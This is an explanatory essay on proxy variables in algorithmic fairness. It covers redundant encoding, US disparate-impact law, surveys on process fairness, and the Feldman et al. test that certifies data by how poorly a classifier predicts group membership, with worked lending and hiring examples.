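# Proxy Variables and the Test of Whether Neutral Data Predict Protected Attributes

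## What a proxy variable is and what the test asks

In the study of discrimination, a proxy variable is information about a person that helps predict a protected attribute but is not itself one. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts decision-makers from using. A postcode is a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, and a first name is usually a good proxy for sex. If a bank deletes the race column from its files, the remaining columns can still contain much of the same information.

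One common check for proxies is to train a model to predict the protected attribute, rather than an outcome such as loan repayment, from the supposedly neutral data and measure how well it does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of the proxies in a dataset by how well a classifier trained on all the other inputs recovers the protected attribute. People often read a good score as a sign that the decision process is unfair. Whether it is such a sign depends on several distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "proxies".

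In most of the decisions at issue, a lender, employer or parole board acts on a model's prediction about a person. The inputs are what the decision-maker knows at the time, such as income, address or length of credit history. The outcome is what the decision-maker cannot know yet, such as whether the applicant will repay. An analyst fits the model to past cases, for which both inputs and outcomes are on record, and the model then predicts the outcome for a new person from that person's inputs.

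### Leaving the protected attribute out

The simplest safeguard is to keep the protected attribute out of the inputs, which researchers call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a system as fair under this standard if its data contain no demographic information and its predictions don't explicitly use any. Much of the standard's appeal is that anyone can check it by reading a list of inputs. It also fits an old idea of equal treatment, that people can't hold a trait against an applicant if they don't know about it.

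Researchers have mostly given up on hiding the protected attribute. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of the term's different meanings, gives the usual reason, which is that machine learning can still effectively recreate a hidden attribute from the others. This problem is called redundant encoding, meaning that the data contain group membership a second time, in another form. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early and influential paper on fair classification, lists discrimination by redundant encoding among the practices that a definition of fairness ought to rule out. After months or years of online activity, a person's membership in a group may be "embedded holographically in the history". The paper cites an informal study of Facebook that found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences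 of his male friends, so deleting his own answer would have hidden very little.

A proxy can be a single input or a combination of several. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as neutral-looking inputs that can each carry the same information as the protected attribute. The American retailer Target reportedly combined purchases of around 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses the Target case to show how an organisation could discriminate against pregnant women without asking anyone whether she was pregnant. Reviewing inputs one at a time and removing the suspicious ones will not catch a proxy built from a combination.

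The historical case is redlining, which Dwork and colleagues define, quoting an encyclopedia of Chicago, as "arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods", generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. A redlining lender needs no racial information about any applicant, because the address serves as a proxy for race. Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as one form of a wider practice, cutting off business with any segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented. A group is over-represented when its share of the segment exceeds its share of the whole population, even if it is not a majority of the segment.

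Redlining in this sense is motivated by race or poverty. A redundant encoding can do similar damage without such a motive. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank whose system, trained on twenty years of data that doesn't include skin colour, learns that people in one postcode tended to default. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of a certain origin, though nobody at the bank intended to. A prejudiced bank could also choose the same postcode deliberately, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than an openly racial rule.

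### Two lenders with the same data

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, who live in two districts.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The lender's file records each applicant's district and house number, but not their group. The best way to guess the group from the file is to guess "A" for every applicant in the North and "B" for every applicant in the South. This is right for 400 people in each district, or 80% of the 1,000 applicants. Without the district, guesses would be right half the time. House numbers don't help, because the example assumes that half of each group's houses in each district have odd numbers.

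One lender approves everyone in the North and no one in the South. It makes 500 loans, 400 to members of A and 100 to members of B, so it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. Another lender approves every odd house number in both districts. It also makes 500 loans, but 250 go to each group, so it approves 50% of each. Both lenders are blind to group and hold the same file, so a test of how well the file predicts group gives 80% for both.

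The example also shows how a blind model can come to behave like the first lender without being instructed to. Suppose that 90% of A and 60% of B repaid their past loans, for reasons that have nothing to do with where they live. In the North, where four borrowers in five belong to A, the repayment rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. In the South it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. A model given only the district will rate every Northerner at 84% and every Southerner at 66%, because those are the most accurate predictions it can make from that input. The district is useful to the model only as a proxy for the group. It is a crude proxy, since the 100 members of A who live in the South get the low rating and the 100 members of B who live in the North get the high one.

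### Three questions

The example of the two lenders separates three questions that the phrase "uses a proxy" conflates: whether the group can be predicted from the data, whether the model uses that information, and whether the result is unjust.

Predictability depends on the data and the population, so the lender's rule does not affect it. The 80% figure is for these 1,000 applicants. If the two groups were evenly mixed across the districts, a file with the same columns would give 50%. Tschantz gives the example of a correlation that is absent in Georgia as a whole but strong in Atlanta, so whether a hiring model's input counts as a proxy depends on where employers use the model.

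Whether an input is used as a proxy depends on the model. Changing an applicant's recorded location from North to South, while keeping the house number the same, changes the first lender's decision but not the second's. Tschantz calls an input's ability to recreate the protected attribute its capacity, and distinguishes this from proxy use, in which the input helps bring about the decision.

Neither answer settles whether anyone has been wronged. Tschantz also measures "bottom line impact", which is whether the decisions end up associated with the protected attribute. By that measure the Northern lender has a large impact and the odd-number lender has none. But Tschantz deliberately leaves the moral and legal questions to others, and a gap in approval rates does not answer them by itself. The Northern lender might be a small cooperative that has only ever operated on that side of town, or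 its managers might have chosen the North because they knew who lived in the South. The rule and the approval rates would be the same, but most people would judge the two cases differently. The odd-number lender treats the groups identically but is still a bad lender, because a house number has nothing to do with repaying a loan. A refused applicant could fairly complain that the rule is arbitrary, but members of A and B could make that complaint in equal numbers.

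A test of predictability shows whether neutral data predict a protected attribute. A finding of unfairness also requires either evidence about what the model does or an argument that the mere availability of the information is objectionable.

### Two other things called proxies

The word has two further uses in the same literature, and both turn up in discussions of fairness.

In one sense, a proxy is a stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure. A hospital that wants to find the patients with the greatest medical need may have no record of it, and may train its model to predict medical costs instead. A parole board would like to know who will reoffend, but its files show only who was convicted again. Tschantz mentions the parole case but sets it aside because the substitution is in the outcome being predicted, not in the inputs. Such a substitution can still harm a protected group.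 Patients who have trouble getting care have lower medical bills than their illness would warrant, so a model trained on costs will underestimate their need. Ceccon and colleagues study this kind of error separately, as label bias. They find that label bias and proxies together can contribute far more to discrimination than the under-representation of a group in the training data, which has received more attention. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, which disadvantages poorer people who live further from work, many of whom have an immigrant background.

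In the other use, the proxy is an estimate of race itself. Lenders rarely observe their applicants' race, so an auditor may have to estimate it, typically from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) calls this estimate "proxy race", but "imputed group label" is less confusing. The same address can be an input to both the lender's model and the auditor's estimate.

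From here on, a proxy variable means an input that carries information about a protected attribute, and nothing else.

### The legal vocabulary

The debate uses two terms from American discrimination law. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and is close to what European lawyers call direct discrimination. It is less clear how far the term extends to proxies. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), a law review article on the pricing of credit, says it covers cases in which a lender directly considers a forbidden characteristic. Sharma describes it more broadly, as the use of demographic information "or proxies" to make decisions. Blindness looks like a complete defence under the narrower description, but the Northern lender may be liable under the broader one, which gives lenders a reason to test for proxies before anyone complains.

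Disparate impact, close to indirect discrimination in Europe, means that a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court read this form of liability into employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps a claim now follows. First, the complaining party shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then respond that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.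 The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, is a rough threshold for the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and agencies generally regard a rate below four fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Northern lender approves 20% of B and 80% of A, a ratio of 25%, which falls far below the threshold. The rule uses only decisions and group membership, so it doesn't measure how much the inputs reveal. The odd-number lender therefore passes with a ratio of 100%, even though anyone can guess the group from its file four times out of five.

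In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a paradox in which a decision-maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. The test for proxies raises a similar problem, because an analyst needs recorded or estimated data on race to check how well the inputs predict it.

US federal agencies are pulling back from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, declared the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional and argued that disparate impact should count only where it points to likely intentional discrimination. Crowell & Moring advised its clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face such claims. The federal personnel office,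 OPM, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its own guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has cut back the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion leaves the ban on intentional discrimination in place, so it does not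 protect an American employer that picks its inputs as a substitute for race.

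## Why predictability is taken as evidence of an unfair process

People give four arguments for treating a process as unfair when its data predict a protected attribute. First, a model can use other inputs as a substitute for the attribute. Second, auditors can often examine a model's inputs when they can't examine the model. Third, inferring a trait that someone chose not to disclose may wrong that person. Fourth, some inputs may be unfair to use whatever the results. Each argument supports a slightly different conclusion and faces a serious objection.

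### Substitution

If the inputs X determine the group G exactly, then G = g(X) for some function g. A lender can then take any decision rule that openly uses the group, d(X, G), and replace G with g(X). The new rule, d(X, g(X)), uses only X as input and makes the same decision about every applicant. If the model is flexible enough to compute g, a ban on G therefore rules out no decisions. If the inputs predict the group imperfectly, the new rule only approximates the original, and some people get the treatment meant for the other group.

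A model can substitute a proxy for a protected attribute without anyone intending it. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit pricing, explains that a protected attribute is useful to a model whenever it helps predict default. Race may help because it stands in for something the lender can't see, such as wealth. Economists call using race this way statistical discrimination. Age may matter more directly, because it affects future income, yet the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age. A model with no age column will tend to rely on other data that correlate with age, just as the blind model in the two-lender example relied on the district.

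Gillis used loan applications from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston to measure how well ordinary mortgage data predict an applicant's age and marital status. A model using the other variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the Boston-area median with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84. This means the model gave a randomly chosen older applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen younger one 84% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For marital status, the AUC was 0.90. The data were mostly traditional lending variables, and Gillis expects lenders with richer data to predict these attributes more accurately.

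So substitution is possible, but a given model may not do it, and the odd-number lender's doesn't. Also, if an AUC of 0.84 for age proved that a process was unfair, nearly every mortgage lender's process would be unfair, and the test could no longer separate careful lenders from careless ones. Gillis concludes that examining inputs is a mistake in the age of machine learning (the "input fallacy" of the title) and that regulators should test the resulting prices.

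### Auditing without the model

A predictability test needs only a table of inputs and a record of each person's group. It doesn't need the model, which a company may treat as a trade secret, or the outcomes, which in lending can take years to arrive. A regulator could therefore run the test before a lender had made any loans. Sharma considers not needing outcomes an advantage in daily practice, because if the definition of "proxy" depended on the outcome, a finding that an input is a proxy would apply to only one prediction task. Lenders already sort inputs in roughly this way. According to research that Sharma cites, many look for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected attribute and keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables".

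The argument works best for ruling out disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues proved in 2015 that if the inputs predict group membership poorly enough, no classifier that uses only those inputs can have a disparate impact on the group.

The test is much less useful for showing that a lender acted unfairly, because the Northern lender and the odd-number lender get the same score. Credit scores present the same difficulty in practice. Sharma notes that they clearly differ between demographic groups, yet the industry has agreed that they pose no risk of disparate treatment. Sharma suggests using accepted inputs like these as reference points when choosing how much group information is too much. This is practical advice, but a threshold chosen this way reflects what lenders have tolerated in the past, whether or not they were right to do so.

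Companies may also keep the inputs secret. Gillis observes that a ban on certain inputs can be enforced only if there is some documentation of what the algorithm used, and a company that hides its model has similar reasons to hide its list of variables.

### Inferring what people did not disclose

Target's pregnancy score seems objectionable even before the company uses it. A customer who has told nobody that she is pregnant loses control of that fact once a retailer works it out from her shopping. On this view, high predictability is bad in itself because anyone who holds the data can find out what people kept to themselves. The argument is strongest for traits that people can conceal, such as pregnancy, religion or sexual orientation, and weaker for sex and race, which a loan officer would often notice in person.

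However, a lender that holds data from which pregnancy could be inferred does not learn who is pregnant unless it makes the inference. The only party certain to make it is the auditor, who trains a classifier to do so and could then apply it to people who never disclosed the trait. The complaint is also about holding the data, whatever decisions follow, so it applies equally to the Northern lender, the odd-number lender and a company that stores the same file but makes no decisions. The natural remedy is to collect less data or delete more of it, and changing the decision rule would not address the complaint.

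### Inputs that are wrong to use

Many people think a judge should not hold a defendant's family against them, even if a father's arrests help predict his son's. This is a claim about process fairness, which concerns how a decision is made rather than its results. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) uses such judgments to measure a model's process fairness, defining it as the share of people who think it fair to use every one of the model's inputs.

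They give three versions, because people may change their minds about an input when they learn what it does. Let U be everyone in the survey and F the set of inputs the model uses.

- **Feature-apriori fairness** uses judgments made without any knowledge of effects. If U(f) is the set of people who think input f fair, the score is the size of the overlap of U(f) across all f in F, divided by the size of U.
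- **Feature-accuracy fairness** treats an input differently if the model is more accurate with it than without it. For such an input, the count also includes people who would accept it on condition that it improves accuracy.
- **Feature-disparity fairness** does the reverse for an input that increases the disparity between groups. The count then includes only people who would accept the input even so.

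To get the judgments, they asked 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about nine inputs for predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The inputs came from data the news organisation ProPublica gathered on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the county had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk-prediction tool. The disparity question was whether an input would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment.

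| Input | Fair even if it increases disparity | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
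| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on every possible subset of the nine inputs, 512 in all. With no inputs, the classifier was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate one reached 68.1%, using age, race, sex, prior offences and two of the juvenile counts. Only 12% of the workers accepted all of its inputs a priori, compared with 34% on the accuracy version of the question and about 10% on the disparity version. The fairest classifier that used any input used only prior offences, which 95%, 97% and 84% of the workers accepted on the three versions. It was 63.0% accurate, about five percentage points below the most accurate classifier. The most accurate classifier that excluded age, sex and race reached 64.5%.

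The scores depend on who rates the inputs. Of the 100 workers surveyed, 84 were white and 3 were Black, though the survey was partly about harm to Black defendants. A larger follow-up, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018), collected 200 judgments of each input and added 30 inputs from New York's stop-and-frisk records. Very conservative workers rated inputs as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the liberal workers lowered their ratings much more when an input increased disparity.

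A deeper objection is that restricting inputs can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Gillis argues that excluding a protected attribute can widen the gaps between groups, and that limiting lenders to pre-approved inputs can entrench disadvantage. Someone committed to process fairness can reply that the claim was never about results, but the survey suggests that many people aren't that committed. Most respondents rejected the use of gender at first, but most accepted it if it improved accuracy. The share who accepted the use of race doubled under the same condition, but 58% still did not call it fair.

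### Why people call an input unfair

The surveys would support the predictability test if people objected to inputs because those inputs reveal or reflect group membership. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) examined people's reasons directly by surveying 576 people in the US, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel broadly matched to the census. The survey described a program that helps judges decide on bail using ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, such as current charges, friends' arrests and school grades. On seven-point scales, people rated how fair each input was to use and how it scored on eight properties.

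The researchers then estimated how each property affected the odds of calling an input fair, holding the other seven constant. An odds ratio of 2 means that each extra point on the scale doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Property of the input | Odds ratio per point |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Can cause the outcome | 1.29 |
| Can be assessed reliably | 1.27 |
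| Under the person's control | 1.18 |
| Can be caused by membership of a protected group | 1.03 (not significant) |
| Private | 0.95 |
| Can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Can create a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Relevance had by far the largest effect on judgments of fairness. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds of "fair" by more than 200 for relevance, and by about 1.2 for "caused by group membership". The 95% confidence interval for group membership runs only from 0.96 to 1.09, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain its small effect. Privacy, the property closest to the argument about undisclosed traits, had a small effect that was barely significant. This evidence is also indirect, because the question was about information that defendants give in answer to a questionnaire, not traits inferred without asking.

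The result comes from only one scenario, and none of the ten inputs was itself a protected attribute. People also disagreed widely about which inputs group membership causes, so the ratings are a noisy measure of what they were thinking. Group membership could still matter indirectly if people who see an input as a stand-in for race also rate it as less relevant.

People object to inputs that no law protects. A majority of the Mechanical Turk workers rated five of the ten inputs unfair, including school behaviour and the quality of a defendant's social life. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants wrote their own fairness criteria for an AI system. Most were about process, and 10 of the 18 process criteria excluded particular inputs. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the person had a telephone.

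### The missing premise

These surveys record judgments about inputs, not predictability. An analyst could compute a model's feature-apriori fairness from the survey answers alone, and could measure how well the defendant data predict race without using the survey.

People's views of which inputs are fair don't always match which inputs predict group membership. Lenders accept credit scores, which carry group information, but hardly anyone would think it fair to refuse a loan because of a house number, which carries none in the example of the two lenders. Voting on inputs one at a time also misses objections to combinations of them. Someone may accept each of 25 shopping items as an input and still object to the pregnancy score calculated from them.

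The follow-up by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that, in the COMPAS and stop-and-frisk data, the inputs people considered fair carried very little information about race. Models with high process fairness therefore also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers warn that this may not hold where inputs that seem fair correlate with a protected attribute.

So the step from "these inputs reveal the group" to "this process is unfair" needs a further premise, such as "an input is unfair to use to the extent that it reveals the group". The bail survey provides little evidence that people believe this. People could be wrong, and philosophers have proposed narrower accounts of which correlated inputs are objectionable. But anyone who relies on the test has to defend some premise of this kind, and the surveys of process fairness are not enough to defend it.

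### Comparing a model's reasoning across groups

Measures of process fairness are still rare. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) list twenty fairness measures and classify only four as procedural. Three are the survey-based scores. The fourth comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*. They object that a list of inputs is not a process, and they consider a model fair to two groups if it reaches its predictions about similar people from both groups in similar ways.

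They compare "ways" using feature attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. Their main method, SHAP, estimates these numbers by varying the inputs and observing how the output changes.

1. Draw 50 people at random from one group and pair each with the most similar person in the other group. Then do the same starting from the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
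2. Compute the attributions for all 200 people, one number per input.
3. Compare the two groups' sets of attributions with a statistical test that repeatedly shuffles the group labels. The score is the p-value, the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

Wang and colleagues tried this on nine datasets. Models they built to be unfair scored 0.012 or less, and those they built to be fair scored at least 0.94, except on a German credit dataset with only 200 test records, where close matches were hard to find and the score was 0.525.

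On COMPAS, a model trained in the ordinary way with race among its inputs scored 0.619 and so passed. Yet its rate of high-risk predictions differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. On the survey-based measure, no model that uses race could score above 0.21 a priori. Wang and colleagues take this as a counterexample to judging a process by its inputs, because the model had access to race but its attributions showed no clear preference for either group. The attribution-based measure therefore provides evidence about what a model does with its inputs, which neither the surveys nor a predictability test can provide. However, an auditor must be able to query the model, so the measure is no help when the model is secret.

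The measure's success on Wang and colleagues' "fair" models doesn't supply the missing premise either. They needed fair inputs to build these models, and they chose inputs that correlated only weakly with the protected attribute. The success is therefore evidence for the measure only if weak correlation makes an input fair.

The matching step can also cause the method to miss proxies. In the Northern lender example, each member of A in the North has a perfect match among the 100 members of B who live there, with the same district and the same kind of house number. The lender treats the two identically, so their attributions are identical, and the same is true in the South. The lender therefore passes, despite the wide gap in its approval rates. In the experiments, the method caught a proxy in an artificial dataset every time, but that proxy was the group label plus a little noise, so people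 in different groups almost never had matching values. The measure is good at detecting proxies that nearly determine the group, but it can miss weaker ones that still cause a lot of harm.

Attributions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues modified trained models until the attribution to the protected attribute was close to zero, but the decisions were still unequal. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Anders and colleagues, also in 2020, proved a more general result that no method in a broad class of after-the-fact explanations can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Wang and colleagues did find that SHAP and two other attribution methods gave nearly the same scores, but they compared them on simple models that nobody had designed to deceive an auditor.

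## Predicting the group from all the inputs together

The best-known predictability test comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014; final version 2015). In its hypothetical example, an employer uses a secret algorithm to decide whom to hire and says that it uses only neutral inputs. An auditor has those inputs and each person's group, and wants to know whether the decisions could have a disparate impact. If the auditor cannot predict the group from the inputs, the algorithm cannot separate the groups very well either.

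The test has five steps.

1. Take the protected attributes out of the inputs, keeping the group as the thing to predict.
2. Train a classifier to guess the group from all the remaining inputs together.
3. Compute the classifier's balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates for the two groups.
4. Estimate p0, the share of the disadvantaged group that the employer selects, and compute the threshold 1/2 − p0/8.
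5. If the error is above the threshold, certify that the data cannot produce a disparate impact. Otherwise, flag the data.

Because the classifier uses all the inputs at once, it can also detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs, but a positive result doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

### Why the test balances the errors

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants belong to the majority and 50 to the minority. A classifier that always guesses "majority" is 95% accurate without using the inputs at all. A classifier that guesses correctly for 80% of each group is less accurate, but its guesses give far more information about which group an applicant belongs to.

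The balanced error rate ranks the two classifiers correctly. The classifier that always guesses "majority" misclassifies none of the majority and all of the minority, so its balanced error is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The other classifier's balanced error is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. When the groups are the same size, balanced error equals ordinary error, as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) note in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*. In the example of the two lenders, the best guess was right for 80% of applicants, so the balanced error is therefore 0.20.

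Most training methods minimise ordinary error, so with 950 people in one group and 50 in the other, they may produce a model that always guesses the majority group. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to mistakes about the smaller group when training a support vector machine, which in its basic form separates two groups with a straight boundary. Here, a mistake about a minority applicant would count 19 times as much as one about a majority applicant. Finding the boundary with the lowest balanced error is computationally intractable in general, so their method minimises an approximation of that error.

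### Turning a decision into a guess

The threshold comes from a short proof. Take any rule that selects a share p0 of the minority and a larger share p1 of the majority. ("Minority" here means the group with the lower selection rate, whatever its size.) Now use the rule's decisions to guess each person's group: "majority" for everyone it selects, and "minority" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong about the minority applicants who got in, a share p0, and about the majority applicants who didn't, a share 1 − p1. Its balanced error is

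(p0 + 1 − p1)/2 = (1 + p0 − p1)/2.

Feldman and colleagues count a rule as having disparate impact if p0 is at most 80% of p1, which is the same as p1 being at least 1.25 × p0. At exactly that point the balanced error is

(1 + p0 − 1.25 × p0)/2 = 1/2 − p0/8,

and a larger p1 only makes it smaller. So every rule with disparate impact doubles as a guess at the group with a balanced error of 1/2 − p0/8 or less. If no classifier can guess that well from the inputs, no rule with that selection rate can have disparate impact, and the auditor can issue the certificate.

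The proof also works in the other direction. An employer with a classifier that guesses the group could select everyone it labels "majority". p0 is then the share of the minority that the classifier mislabels. This hiring rule has disparate impact if the classifier's balanced error is at most 1/2 − p0/8.

The proof works for any ratio τ, not just 80%, and del Barrio and colleagues give the general threshold as 1/2 − (p0/2)(1/τ − 1). A stricter standard of 90%, for example, gives a threshold of 1/2 − p0/18.

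### Two cases

The lender that approves only the North selects 20% of group B and 80% of group A. Predicting the group from its decisions gives a balanced error of (1 + 0.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.20, and the threshold is 1/2 − 0.2/8 = 0.475. The error is far below the threshold, so the auditor flags the data.

Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants from each group and hires 100 from the minority and 500 from the majority. The selection rates are 1% and 5%, so the balanced error is (1 + 0.01 − 0.05)/2 = 0.48. This is close to chance, although the employer hires majority applicants at five times the minority rate. The error is still below the threshold of 0.49875, so an auditor who measured the error exactly would flag the data. But in a test sample of 100 people from each group, the rule would pick about one minority applicant and five majority applicants, so the evidence would rest on a difference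 of about four people.

The balanced error stays high because it depends on the difference between the selection rates, whereas the 80% rule uses their ratio. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that the difference equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. In the hiring example, the difference is only four percentage points because the employer rejects nearly everyone.

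### What a flag establishes

The auditor also flags the odd-number lender, which approves 50% of each group, because the best classifier's error on the same file is still 0.20, below the lender's threshold of 1/2 − 0.5/8 = 0.4375. The theorem shows that some decision rule using this file would have a disparate impact, as the Northern lender's does, but not that the odd-number lender's rule has one.

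A flag can even be wrong about whether such a rule exists. The auditor computes the threshold from the employer's selection rate, but the backward direction of the proof requires the rate at which the classifier labels minority applicants "majority". Suppose the only input is a driving licence, which 96% of the majority and 90% of the minority hold. The best classifier labels licence holders "majority" and everyone else "minority", and its balanced error is (0.90 + 0.04)/2 = 0.47. If the employer selects 20% of the minority, the threshold is 0.475, so the auditor flags the data. But if the employer hired only licence holders, the minority's selection rate would be 90/96, or 94%, of the majority's, and no other rule based on the licence gives a lower ratio.

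An auditor can catch this mistake by treating the classifier's guesses as decisions and computing their selection ratio. The mistake can't happen if the classifier's balanced error is 0.4 or less. Menon and Williamson prove that a rule's selection ratio is never more than twice its balanced error, so selecting the people such a classifier labels "majority" must give a ratio of 80% or less.

### What a certificate covers

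A certificate is a claim about every rule that someone could build from the inputs, so it depends on the lowest balanced error any classifier could achieve. Del Barrio and colleagues show that this error is (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups. Each way of using the inputs to sort people into two piles puts some share of each group in the first pile, and d is the largest possible difference between those shares. In the two-district example, the best split is North against South, which gives d = 80% − 20% = 60% and a lowest error of 0.20.

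Any selection rule also sorts people into two sets, so the groups' selection rates can differ by at most d. If the lowest possible error is 0.48, for example, no rule can select the groups at rates more than four percentage points apart. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on how selective the rule is.

| Minority selected | Majority selected, at most | Selection ratio, at least | Threshold | Result when the lowest error is 0.48 |
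|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 93% | 0.4375 | Certify |
| 20% | 24% | 83% | 0.475 | Certify |
| 10% | 14% | 71% | 0.4875 | Flag |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.49875 | Flag |

A certificate therefore covers only rules that select at least as large a share of the minority as the auditor assumed. If the auditor certifies a company's data on the assumption that it hires 20% of minority applicants, the certificate doesn't cover a graduate scheme that accepts 1% of them. When the selection rate is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible value, which gives the highest threshold and so makes a certificate hardest to get.

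As the minority's selection rate approaches zero, the threshold approaches one half and a certificate becomes impossible. Menon and Williamson conclude that disparate impact is compatible with a balanced error of one half. Their formal example is a rule that selects nobody, but the ratio of the selection rates is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An employer that hires one in 1,000 majority applicants and no minority applicants, for example, has a selection ratio of zero and a balanced error of 0.4995. The error approaches one half as the employer hires even fewer people.

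Feldman and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this weakness by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire. That would lower the minority's selection rate and push the threshold towards one half, but the tactic may not work as well as they fear. If the majority's selection rate stays at 30% while the minority's falls from 10% to 1%, the balanced error of the company's own rule falls from 0.40 to 0.355, so the disparity becomes easier to detect. Anyone who can see the hiring figures could also compare the two rates directly.

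Other researchers certify the difference between selection rates instead of the ratio, which removes the need to know how selective a rule will be. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) relies on a result by Gupta and colleagues about mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information between the data and the group is low enough, the difference between selection rates stays small for every model later built on the data. This guarantee is weaker for very selective decisions, because a difference of four points can mean selection rates of 5% and 1%, with one group selected five times as often as the other.

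The certificate also assumes that the employer uses only the inputs in the table. Feldman and colleagues assume that the employer is not secretly using the protected attribute, because such a lie would be much harder to detect. Even an honest employer needs a new test if it adds data after passing, such as its applicants' postcodes.

### Why a failed prediction is weak evidence

An auditor observes only the errors of the classifiers they have tried, not the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. If one of those classifiers predicts the group well for people outside its training data, the inputs must contain information about the group. If they all fail, the inputs may lack that information, or the classifiers may not have been good enough to use it.

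A small change to the two-district example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of each group lives in each district. In the North, members of A live at odd numbers and members of B at even numbers, and in the South it's the other way round. Neither the district nor the house number predicts the group on its own. Basic logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each input, so it will estimate both effects as zero and do no better than chance. A model that can treat odd numbers differently in each district will be right every time. An auditor who used logistic regression would certify the file, even though a lender with a better model could use it to work out every applicant's group.

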